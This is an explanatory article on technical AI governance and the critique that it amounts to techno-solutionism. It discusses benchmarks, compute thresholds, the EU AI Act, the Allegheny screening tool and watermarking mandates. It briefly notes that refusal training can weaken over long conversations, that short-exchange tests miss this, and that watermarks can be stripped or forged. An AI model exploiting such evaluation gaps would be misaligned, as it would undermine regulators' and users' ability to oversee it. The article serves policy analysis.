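# The techno-solutionism critique of technical AI governance

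## What technical AI governance is

Technical AI governance supplies the measurements and tools that lawmakers, regulators, courts and companies use to find out what an AI system does and to enforce rules about it. Examples include tests of whether a model can help with a dangerous task, counts of the computation used to train it, hidden signals that mark text or images as machine-made, and statistical audits of hiring software. Several of these tools have moved from research papers into laws, company policies and a court settlement. Critics object that the field encourages techno-solutionism, meaning reliance on technical fixes alone for problems that are partly social or political.

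The name "technical AI governance" is recent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024, revised 2025), a survey by more than thirty researchers, defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The researchers began by searching two scholarly databases for papers on technical AI governance and found no matching titles or abstracts. They use "governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI, and "technical" to mean work that draws on mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences.

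The definition leaves out most of what people call AI safety. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon falls outside it, because the training makes the model itself safer. A test that lets a regulator check whether the model refuses falls inside. The boundary is not always clear. The survey acknowledges this for security research, where a method that stops outsiders from retraining a model for malicious ends could fall inside or outside the definition.

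### Three functions and a grid

Reuel and colleagues give technical AI governance three jobs. The first is to identify where governance is needed. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can warn of convincing fake videos before they spread. The second is to inform decisions. A government choosing between a register of AI systems and a duty to disclose information about them needs to know which would work, and that may depend on technical details. The third is to improve a government's options, mainly by making rules enforceable. If outside auditors could reliably test a model through its ordinary public interface, for instance, a safety requirement would be easier to enforce because the auditors would not have to take the developer's word.

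The survey organises the open problems in a grid of targets and capacities. Targets are the parts of AI that governance can act on: data, computing hardware (usually called "compute"), models and algorithms, and deployment, which is the use of a finished system in the world. Capacities are the things an overseer needs to be able to do. Four of them apply to each target separately: assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying claims about it, and securing it against theft or tampering. The other two apply across all the targets. Operationalisation turns principles and laws into technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring tracks where AI development is heading and who is involved. The survey fills the grid with 101 example research questions.

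One verification problem for compute is determining where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips, but smuggling them is easy, and once a chip has left the country the authorities cannot tell where it is or who owns it. Under one proposal, trusted servers at known locations would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

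Testers can assess a model by giving it tasks and seeing what it does, but failures are hard to interpret. A model that does not produce instructions for a cyberattack may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Tests of behaviour therefore give only a lower bound on what a model might do.

Outside evaluators want to examine AI models closely, but developers worry that evaluators will leak or copy the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. One possible solution is to run the tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip, so that evaluators get results without seeing the weights.

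The last example, from verification and deployment, is detecting AI-generated content. A developer can watermark the output with a hidden signal that a detector can find, or attach signed information about how the file was made. Lawmakers in several places have already asked for such measures. Reuel and colleagues judged the European Union's version "currently unrealizable" with the tools available when they wrote.

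Most of the entries in this grid describe something an overseer would like to do, and they are listed because doing it is not yet possible, or only partly possible.

### Proxies, validity and targets

Nearly every existing tool relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what a rule is really about. A landlord who wants to know whether an applicant will pay the rent asks for payslips, because income is documented and often goes with reliability, though the two are not the same. Regulators similarly treat training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a sign of how much risk the model poses.

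How good a proxy is depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, if an arithmetic test is made up of long written problems, a child who adds well but reads badly will fail, and the teacher will wrongly conclude that the child is bad at arithmetic. The idea comes from testing things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

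AI researchers face the same difficulty with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) separates a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Each step from one part to the next can go wrong. For example, if a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the numbers will have been chosen to be easy to work with, and a good score will not predict how well the model calculates with harder ones.

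Twenty-nine expert reviewers used this scheme to assess 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

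*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks to support the view that poor validity, or poor evidence for it, makes many of them "largely useless, misleading". That goes somewhat further than the figures support, since a benchmark published without evidence of validity may still measure the right thing. But the 53.4% figure is generous, because it includes benchmarks whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The review also covers research benchmarks, not the tests that a law or a company's safety policy relies on. Probably nobody knows how valid many of these benchmarks are, which is already awkward for a regulator who wants to use one.

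A valid test of a model may still not measure the model's effects on people. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, a talk by one of the survey's two lead authors, cited figures from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. On average, developers scored 89% for reporting their models' capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for impacts. Bucknall suggested that secrecy may not fully explain the low score for impacts, because developers may have no good way to measure them.

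A proxy can also work at first and then fail because people act on it. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some of them will learn to hang up early, and the number will rise while the service gets worse. This tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Reuel and colleagues report a version of it in tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many agent benchmarks hold back too few unseen questions, so developers end up with agents that fit the test but lack the ability it is meant to measure.

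Export controls are an example of a technical measure backed by law. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips, defined by technical specifications. Until Washington tightened the rules a year later, sellers could meet the specifications and still defeat their purpose. Nvidia's A800 chip, for example, complied with them, could still handle complex AI tasks, and sold very well in China during that year.

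### Rules that set goals and rules that name tools

A fire code might set a goal, such as getting everyone out of a building in time, or require a specific tool, such as a sprinkler on every floor. An inspector can check the sprinklers in an afternoon, but a building with working sprinklers and locked exits would pass the sprinkler rule. The goal covers locked exits too, but somebody has to judge whether the building meets it, and the owner may not know in advance what they will decide.

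AI policy contains both kinds, sometimes within one statute. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compares policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technology each would need. Some of the goals are very broad. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document, states, "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." Chinese rules from 2021 require services that recommend content to "actively transmit positive energy".

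The most important law in this debate is the EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission, the Act sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, must meet strict obligations before they can go on the market. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, are largely free of rules. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, which the Commission's AI Office enforces. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include AI used in employment.

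The Act uses a measurement for general-purpose models, presuming that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. For the data behind high-risk systems, it sets a goal of "appropriate statistical properties", with attention to possible biases. According to the position paper, reducing bias requires a definition of fairness, and no definition is generally accepted.

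So a goal still requires a tool, but the choice of tool is postponed and often passed to someone else, such as a standards committee or an auditor. Bucknall describes this process as a ladder of concreteness that runs from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards, with more need for technical expertise at every step. Bucknall thinks policymakers and engineers should move back and forth between these steps. For example, engineers might propose several ways of counting training compute. Policymakers would then see that one captures many models and another only a handful, decide which result they wanted, and return the work to the engineers. Bucknall concedes that such an exchange is hard to set up.

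The opposite risk is that a tool seems more reliable than it is. The *Open Problems* survey considers a licensing scheme that requires safety tests before a product goes on sale. It argues that because such tests are still unreliable, the scheme could fail to make products safe and also give the public a false sense of security.

### What the field concedes

In both papers, Reuel and colleagues reject techno-solutionism by name. The position paper acknowledges that governing AI involves "complex, value-laden decisions" and calls for legal, political and social knowledge as well as technical knowledge. The *Open Problems* survey warns that technical fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems that then need fixing. It calls many of the tools it lists "hypothetical and speculative" and does not claim that anyone can build them. Some of the tools are also dual-use, meaning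 they can be used for harm as well as good. For example, hardware that reveals secret training of very large models could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* states that solving every problem it lists would not solve AI governance, because some of the capacities it describes conflict (wide access to a model makes it harder to secure) and because many questions are not technical. Its example of a non-technical question is how to give the countries that AI affects a proper say in international decisions about it.

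These are substantial admissions, and they make it hard to accuse the researchers of believing that engineering will settle everything, but they only partly answer the critique. The survey takes no position on whether the governance proposals it discusses are desirable or effective, yet it claims that progress on the technical problems can make governance more robust "on net". It gives little argument for that claim, which is the one a critic would dispute. Disclaimers in a research paper also tend not to be repeated elsewhere, so a legislature can adopt a tool without considering the warnings that came with it.

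Watermarking is Bucknall's own example of policy getting ahead of the technology. In the 2025 talk, Bucknall recalled that watermarking had been "a massive thing in policymaking circles" a couple of years earlier, although nobody was sure that a watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. Bucknall thought the gap between policy and technical reality had since narrowed, but still called the foundations shaky. More fundamentally, Bucknall questioned what policymakers wanted watermarks to achieve, especially in text, which anyone can reword.

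Research might remove the first doubt, but the second concerns the purpose of the rule. For the first, the position paper recommends that researchers build the tools that laws already assume. For the second, it recommends that governments bring in more people who understand the technology, so that officials can judge what a rule would demand before they adopt it. Governments have much more recruiting to do. According to the 2017 graduation data that the paper cites, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% went to private companies.

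## The three objections and the reply

Critics of technical AI governance raise three main objections, and they have taken many of their arguments from older disputes about dams, criminal courts and children's use of social media. The false-precision objection is that a number or test result looks more exact, or more closely tied to the harm, than it is. The displacement objection is that engineers end up treating choices about values, and about who gains or loses, as technical ones. The immature-mandate objection is that technical research encourages lawmakers to require tools that are not ready. Defenders' main answer is the enforceability reply, which holds that nobody can enforce a rule without some way to measure and check compliance.

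### From technological fixes to techno-legal solutionism

In 1967 the physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested that what he called technological fixes could offer shortcuts around social problems, or at least shrink them to a manageable size. The best-known attack on the idea is Evgeny Morozov's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which calls it "solutionism". *Techno-legal Solutionism* (Angel and boyd, 2024) quotes Morozov's warning that quick fixes can "easily undermine support for more ambitious" reforms. This is a stronger complaint than saying that fixes fail, because even a fix that works fairly well could use up the support that a better reform needed.

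Officials have their own reasons to like technical answers, some of which the historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and later work. His *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007) traced modern cost–benefit analysis to agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, where engineers practised it before economists took it up. Officials whom politicians did not trust could defend a decision by pointing to standard rules of calculation instead of their own judgement. A waterway project needed a ratio of benefits to costs above 1.0. But as Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) recounts, people fought over how to count the benefits and classify the costs, and the assessments changed with the politics. Another review, *In Numbers We Trust* in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the railways' opposition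 to waterway projects exposed the limits of the Corps' claim to objectivity. Much of the political argument moved to the inputs, though the ratio presumably also gave opponents something definite to argue with.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) brought the criticism into machine learning. It describes five traps for researchers who try to build fair algorithms. The "solutionism trap" is to overlook the possibility that the best response to a problem involves no technology. Researchers can also reuse a tool in a setting it does not suit (the portability trap), or ignore how people change their behaviour once the tool is introduced (the ripple effect trap). The other two, the framing and formalism traps, come up below because they underlie the charges of false precision and displacement.

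Five years later danah boyd, one of the researchers on that paper, and the legal scholar María Angel applied the criticism to legislators. They used the term "techno-legal solutionism" for laws that order companies to solve a social problem through technical design. Their example was the Kids Online Safety Act, a US Senate bill first introduced in 2022. The December 2023 version would have required online platforms to take "reasonable measures" in their design and operation to prevent and mitigate listed harms to minors, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders and bullying.

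Angel and boyd compare this with ordering carmakers to make sure that drivers are never distracted and never crash, instead of ordering carmakers to fit seatbelts. A platform cannot make a child's classmates include them, or stop news of a disaster from causing anxiety. It is also unclear whether platforms cause the harms on the list. A National Academies panel found that social media use is associated with both good and bad outcomes, and rejected the strong causal claims common in public debate. Somebody would also have to decide what harms a child. Angel and boyd report fears that state attorneys general would use the law against LGBTQ content, or that companies would remove such content to avoid lawsuits.

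The car comparison overstates the bill, which required reasonable measures, not the elimination of the harms. The critics' better objection is that nobody would have known which measures were reasonable, because the bill gave no agency the power to define them in binding rules. Supporters of design duties can also reply that the duties are partly meant to decide who bears the burden. Public Knowledge's *The Kids Aren't Alright Online* (2025) defends "safety by design" for moving responsibility from families to the companies that profit from the platforms. That division can be fair even if no company can guarantee the result.

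In *Nerd Harder*, a 2025 paper from the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy, Lorcan Neill, Evan Ringel and a co-author extended the analysis to state laws. The title mocks the idea that engineers could solve any problem if they tried harder. The paper identifies three patterns. The "checklist fallacy" reduces safety to a list of technical features, such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. The "false promise of age verification" is the assumption that checking identity will prevent harm. The "design determinism myth" exaggerates how far design controls what people do. An earlier draft counted twenty-two states with online privacy laws for children, nineteen with age checks for adult content, twelve with age checks for social media and six with design codes.

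The two analyses partly conflict over autoplay. Angel and boyd accept limits on it as the sort of specific design rule that a legislature can reasonably impose, and they want lawmakers to look for a "digital seatbelt". Neill, Ringel and their co-author treat Florida's list of features, which includes autoplay, as an example of the checklist fallacy. Critics can then object that a law stating an outcome demands the impossible and that a law listing features is a checklist. Angel and boyd suggest a way out, which is that design rules should "adhere closely to causality". Applying that standard requires evidence on whether autoplay harms children, which calling a law solutionist does not provide.

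### False precision

The false-precision objection has three premises: a tool measures a proxy for a harm, the proxy can diverge from the harm, and the people who use the result treat it as a measure of the harm itself. The conclusion is that a rule based on the measurement will inspire more confidence than the evidence justifies. The third premise matters most, because without it the objection is only that measurement is difficult, which the people who build the tools already know.

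Selbst and colleagues give the example of criminal courts where judges see a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. A developer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity will stay below a given percentage. But the score is only a recommendation. If judges follow it only some of the time, or depart from it more often for one group, the guarantee no longer applies to who goes to jail. Selbst and colleagues say a developer falls into the "framing trap" by measuring only the software when fairness depends on the whole court.

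An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute applies similar reasoning to AI risk. The levees in New Orleans broke during Hurricane Katrina, and the authorities later built a $14.5 billion flood-control system around the city. Weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people. The essay compares the levees to AI models. Government testers examine the models for dangerous abilities but pay less attention to the people and organisations around them. For example, chatbot developers train models to refuse certain content, but that training can become less effective in long conversations, which a test made up of short exchanges would miss.

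The comparison is useful, but it also shows the objection's limits. A stronger levee does hold back water, so fixing one component can be worth the money even when it leaves other causes of death untouched. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the levee's height as a measure of the city's overall safety.

Some evidence suggests that AI metrics leave out effects on society. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, cites a comparison of 43 national AI strategies with the indices that rank countries on AI, which found that the indices underrepresented social impact. Fourie also cites an analysis of just over 100 AI safety evaluations, which found, preliminarily, that no single evaluation could reliably measure a system's effect on society. Neither result shows that officials had been fooled.

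To show that the objection applies to a particular tool, a critic would need to show that the tool's results predict the harm poorly and that decision-makers relied on them anyway. The objection would fail if the results did predict the harm, or if decision-makers used them only to choose what to examine more closely.

### Displacement

The displacement objection is more political, and it does not depend on the tool being inaccurate. In outline:

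1. Anyone who builds a measurement has to choose what to count and which errors to tolerate.
2. Some of those choices favour one group over another, or take a side in a dispute about values.
3. Engineers, companies or officials make the choices in a setting that treats them as technical, where the people affected have little or no say.
4. So the tool removes from politics decisions that belong there.

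Selbst and colleagues support the first two steps with what they call the formalism trap. Software that screens CVs can make two kinds of mistake. If interviews follow, letting through a weak candidate adds only a little work, whereas a good candidate whom the software rejects may never get another look. In a criminal court, wrongly labelling somebody dangerous can keep that person locked up. Which mistake matters more depends on the setting and on people's values, and conflicts between definitions of fairness cannot be resolved by mathematics alone. Selbst and colleagues add that people should be able to keep contesting what fairness means, and that anyone who fixes one definition in code without an open process is taking a side.

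#### The Allegheny screening tool

The third step is a claim about how institutions behave. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) looked for evidence of it in official paperwork. One of their three cases is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in August 2016. When someone reports suspected maltreatment to the county's child welfare hotline, the tool scores the family's risk. The county described the project as a model of responsible AI governance, and its process included an outside ethical review and two evaluations.

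Pandey and Saxena read twenty-two documents: eight on the Allegheny tool, seven on police facial recognition in Detroit and seven on the control of surveillance technology in Oakland, California. The Allegheny documents are the 2014 request for proposals, a report on the model's development, the ethical review with the county's response, the two evaluations, two versions of a public question-and-answer sheet, and a 2024 summary of evaluation findings.

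They used critical discourse analysis, a method that treats the wording of a document as evidence about power. For each text, they recorded whether community members were quoted, paraphrased, represented by a statistic or left out; what words described the members' contribution; what words justified the decision; where in the document the members' views appeared; and what members had said elsewhere that the document omitted. Pandey built the coding scheme from the first ten documents and applied it to the rest. Saxena independently coded all twenty-two, and the two settled their differences by discussion. They did not calculate an agreement statistic.

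Pandey and Saxena's main finding about Allegheny is that no document they found shows the families whose records the tool uses taking part in the county's "community engagement". The 2019 question-and-answer sheet states, "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project." It mentions six project-specific meetings, three of them at early stages with "key external stakeholders". The process evaluation identifies the stakeholders as the department's own staff and leaders, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. People at the meetings did discuss whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters assured them that it used only data the county already had.

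In separate research from 2019, affected families raised a more basic objection, challenging the use of poverty as a sign that parents might mistreat their children. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that recorded this challenge, even to reject it. The ethical reviewers concentrated on how accurately the data predicted risk rather than on whether poverty should count, and warned of "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

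This is good evidence of what the county wrote down but weaker evidence of what happened. Pandey and Saxena say they included one community-written document for each case, but their list contains none for Allegheny. The families' challenge comes from a research paper outside the twenty-two documents, so the comparison cannot show whether families raised it with the county and were ignored, or never had the chance to raise it. The passage about the six meetings accounts for only three of them. The categories also came from the theory the study was meant to support, which makes it easier to find what the theory predicts.

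Reading documents also cannot show that the tool caused the exclusion. Hotline staff were already deciding which calls to investigate before 2016, and families may have had no more influence over those decisions then. Showing displacement in the strong sense would require comparing families' influence before and after the county adopted the tool, or comparing it with the influence of families in a similar county that did not adopt one.

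#### Decisions built into technology

Pandey and Saxena studied an agency that consulted people badly. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe political decisions that companies made with little or no consultation. They compare the histories of ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters, and find a tendency they call depoliticization, in which people settle a contestable question by building the answer into a technology or institution, where others can no longer easily challenge it.

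Google's Chrome browser is their clearest example. In 2019 Google announced a new interface for browser extensions. Under the old one, an ad blocker could inspect each request a web page made and cancel it. Under the new one, the blocker has to submit its rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many can be active. Google cited security and performance. Ad blockers were still allowed, but a company that sells advertising had decided how much they could do. Firefox kept the old interface, so users who want the stronger blockers can switch to it.

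In the case of spam, people's inboxes improved substantially while their organised capacity to challenge the rules on spam collapsed. This matters for the displacement objection because it suggests that a tool can work well for each user and still leave users collectively with less control. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for part of this, which is that better filters won the contest with spammers, so people had less reason to organise. Their cases show that a technical choice can settle a political question, but they concern companies designing products, not regulators measuring compliance. Whether public measurements also settle political questions has to be established case by case.

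The Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds the problem in AI regulation itself. Under many risk frameworks, the companies that develop or use AI identify the risks and decide how to address them. The essay warns that a small group of wealthy firms could shape what regulators and the public understand by compliance. It notes that other scholars consider this the only realistic arrangement, since companies have most of the expertise. It proposes starting with a harm, mapping the people and systems that produce it, and bringing in outsiders who know about that harm. This would widen the range of tools and people involved and still allow model testing.

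The displacement objection holds for a given tool if its design settles who gains or loses and the people affected have no practical way to challenge it. The objection fails if an accountable body made the choice openly and can be made to reconsider it. Improving the tool does not by itself answer the objection. A more accurate test reduces false precision, but it may make a political choice harder to challenge because officials can say that the test works.

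### Immature mandates

According to the immature-mandate objection, lawmakers who need an answer take the publication of a promising method as proof that it works, and write it into law before it is ready. Companies then have to install something that fails, or claim compliance that nobody can test. On this argument, technical research can lead to worse laws even when every paper is honest about its limits.

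The writer Cory Doctorow described a version of this in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that politicians who have committed to something technically impossible "desperately latch onto scholarly work" as evidence that it could be done. His examples were the European Union's proposal for copyright filters on everything users upload and the age checks in the UK's Online Safety Act. But in this account, the politicians choose the policy first and look for research afterwards. If so, the research is a pretext, and the same law might have passed without it.

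Age verification seems to fit the rest of the argument. The draft of *Nerd Harder* describes a technology that has to be both accurate and private, which the researchers consider an unsolved problem. Some methods require identity documents, and simple deception defeats others. States required age checks anyway. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 is an older example. It made schools and libraries install filters when software could not reliably separate material harmful to children from material they had a right to see.

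Laws sometimes require immature technology, however, to force companies to develop it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut major exhaust pollutants by 90% within a few years, although the industry had no proven way to do so. After some delay, catalytic converters became standard on most new American cars in 1975. Regulators could tell whether the technology worked by measuring exhaust emissions, and they could move the deadline. Requiring an unready tool is much more dangerous when the law provides no way to find out that it has failed.

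The evidence for or against this objection is therefore in the law's history. The objection holds if lawmakers relied on research despite its warnings that the tool was not ready, and the tool then failed in use. It does not hold if lawmakers waited for good evidence, left companies free to use other methods, or set a deadline that produced a working tool.

### The enforceability reply

Defenders of technical work start from the position of somebody who has to apply the law:

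1. A legal duty does little unless someone can find out whether a company has broken it.
2. Outsiders often cannot find this out for AI without technical tools, because the evidence lies inside a model, a chip or a set of data.
3. Without such tools, regulators have to take the company's word.
4. So anyone who wants these duties to bind has a reason to want the tools.

Reuel and colleagues make roughly this case when they describe tests, outside access and verification as ways to improve a government's options. The argument is that some technical tools are necessary, and it leaves open whether they are enough.

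Some of the best support for the reply comes from critics. One of Angel and boyd's complaints about the Kids Online Safety Act is that its duty of care had "no clear measurable outcome". They contrast it with the Data Care Act, a bill that would have required companies to secure personal data against unauthorised access. A break-in happens inside the company's own system and an investigator can establish that it occurred, whereas depression has many causes outside the platform and is hard to measure. If critics fault a duty because nobody can measure its success, measurement must matter to them as well.

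Research on algorithmic auditing, in which outsiders test a system and publish the results, offers more direct evidence. An audit published in 2018 tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. Five companies are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that publishing a measurement can change what companies do.

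The dispute over facial recognition went beyond accuracy, however. Pandey and Saxena report that the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council in 2020 that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Better error rates would answer the complaint about bias but not Petty's demand that the city stop using the technology.

In the Allegheny dispute, the argument that workers were correcting the tool also depends on measurement. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate at which the county investigated reports. Workers reduced the gap to 9% by using their own judgement.

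Another argument is that formal work can bring a political choice into the open. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways computing can help people who want social reform. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it, draw new attention to an old problem, and show that a proposed technical solution is impossible. Because a computer needs explicit instructions, it can also force an institution to state its goal and the information it will use. Poor families can more easily challenge a written list of variables that includes signs of poverty than a caseworker's private suspicion of them.

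That works against displacement only if the list is public and somebody has to respond. In Allegheny, families objected to the use of poverty, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document that dealt with their objection. Making a choice explicit lets people argue about it but doesn't give them a right to change it.

The reply also proves less than some supporters might like, because its first premise requires only a way to find out whether a company broke a rule, and measuring a model is just one way to do that. Courts decide negligence cases by asking what an ordinarily prudent person would have done. A ban can be even easier to check. In Oakland, for example, the police need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, and an inspector could look for the vote without testing any software. The argument for technical tools is strongest when a rule covers what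 a system does or how the developer built it.

### Authority, trigger and remedy

Even a valid measurement does not oblige anyone to act. To govern a company or an agency, a rule needs a named authority that must respond, a result that triggers that duty, and a remedy the authority can order. The face-analysis audits had none of these in law. They worked through publicity, which probably depends on the company caring about its reputation and on the fault being cheap to fix.

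Oakland's ordinance specifies a trigger, an authority and a remedy. A proposal to acquire surveillance technology triggers review by the city council, which can refuse it. Before approving a proposal, the council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are safe. Detroit passed a similar ordinance in 2021, after the dispute over facial recognition, but it lets the police act without council approval in "exigent circumstances". The police department decides which circumstances qualify, so it controls the trigger for a rule meant to restrain it.

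Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped Oakland: a power to refuse that existed before any consultation, a commission independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual reports. These were still not enough. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and according to a lawsuit, the police and the city attorney's office withheld documents the commission had asked for. An authority needs information and staff as well as legal power. The Allegheny evaluations, by contrast, included plenty of measurement, but Pandey and Saxena describe no result that would have obliged the county to stop using the tool.

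### Insufficient or harmful?

Much of the evidence above supports the claim that technical tools are insufficient, which neither side disputes. Reuel and colleagues have already conceded it. On the other side, Fourie presents the deliberative approach as a complement to risk assessment, and Angel and boyd would accept a well-chosen design rule. The two sides disagree about whether tools also do harm by crowding out politics, and this harm does not follow from the tools being insufficient. A smoke alarm is insufficient fire protection, but it does harm only if people who buy one stop doing something more useful.

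The crowding-out claim holds only if better political action would have taken place without the tool. Morozov and *Nerd Harder* suggest how the tool could displace that action. Quick fixes attract the money and attention that slower reforms need, and they let politicians announce that they have solved the problem. This is plausible, but *Nerd Harder* asserts the diversion without measuring it. It calls the differences between state laws "natural experiments" but mainly compares their text. A test would compare, for example, what happened to spending on young people's mental health in states that passed age-verification laws and in similar states that did not.

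Gamba and colleagues come closer because they follow organised opposition over many years. The spam case is consistent with crowding out, but also with users losing interest once their inboxes were clean, and the two explanations call for different responses.

Tools can also draw people into politics. Selbst and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica criticised because its error rates differed between groups. The score's maker defended it with a different measure of fairness. A measurement had helped to start a public argument about what fairness required. This one famous case does not show that measurement usually has this effect.

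Defenders have the same difficulty in reverse, because a tool can be necessary for enforcement without its introduction improving matters. A regulator might need an audit to enforce a rule and still find that the audit gives companies an easy way to look responsible. The claim by Reuel and colleagues that technical progress can make governance more robust "on net" depends, like the claim about crowding out, on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Neither side has much evidence of that kind, so general arguments will not do much more to resolve the dispute.

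### Five questions for each case

Individual cases can still show which objections apply to which tools. Five questions separate them:

1. Does the measure track the harm? The evidence should come from the conditions in which people use the system, and it should include the cases that the measure misses.

2. Who chose it? A legislature, a standards committee and a company's own engineers answer to different people. It also matters whether those affected could have objected to the aim as well as to the details.

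3. Was it ready? The relevant date is when the duty began to apply. A tool that matures later may vindicate a law that forced its development, but it does not help a regulator in the meantime.

4. Who can check it? An outsider needs access to the system or its records, and enough skill and staff to use that access. If only the company can run the test, the regulator is still taking its word.

5. What follows from failure? The rule should identify a result that counts as failure, a person or body that must act on it, and something they can order, such as a fine, a repair or an end to the system's use.

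## Legal duties to mark AI-generated content

Companies can mark AI-generated content with a label people notice, such as a caption reading "made with AI", or with a mark only software can read, such as a hidden watermark or provenance metadata (a signed record attached to the file). Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required software-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Governments began asking for such marks in 2023, when nobody could make one that reliably survived tampering, so these requirements are an obvious test of the objection that governments mandate immature technology.

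### From pledges to law

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) traces the European duty to an opinion from a French committee on digital ethics, which proposed watermarks for text from large language models. The G7 governments discussed the idea in Japan in 2023. That July, seven American AI companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or something similar. In October, President Biden issued an executive order directing federal agencies to identify tools for labelling and detecting synthetic content.

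The order defined watermarking as embedding information "which is typically difficult to remove". Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watermarking*, a study of American and European policy documents, that this definition assumed some robustness. NIST, the US standards agency, was more cautious in the guidance it wrote in response to the order, warning that compression, cropping or a simple find-and-replace could remove some marks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

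By then the European Union had made marking compulsory. Its lawmakers already had access to a 2023 European Parliament briefing, which Fábrega and colleagues quote, on the weaknesses of watermarking. The briefing warned that people could remove or alter watermarks, that attackers could plant them in human work, and that detectors could produce false positives. It recommended other measures alongside watermarks, including outside audits and media literacy campaigns. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, qualifying the marking duty and giving companies about two years to prepare.

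### What Article 50(2) requires

The duty to mark AI-generated content falls on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name. Article 50(4) has separate rules for deployers, the organisations that use such a system. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If a newspaper publishes a deepfake, for example, the provider of the image generator has to mark the file and the newspaper has to label the picture.

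Article 50(2) requires outputs to be marked in a machine-readable format, but a person looking at the content may not see the mark. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, gives the example of a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. The article's wording does not also require a human-readable label, although Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) interpret it that way in *Transparency as Architecture*.

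Outputs must also be detectable as artificially generated or manipulated, which rules out a mark that no tool can find. The article does not specify who must be able to detect them. A provider could arguably comply by running a private detector for regulators, which would not help a reader check a suspicious picture.

Finally, the provider's technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", terms the Act does not define. A robust mark on a synthetic picture would survive cropping. A reliable detector would find the mark and rarely flag a genuine photograph. An interoperable system would let a newsroom check pictures from many companies with one tool. Effectiveness is harder to separate from the other requirements, though the EU's Code of Practice connects it with whether people can understand the detector's result.

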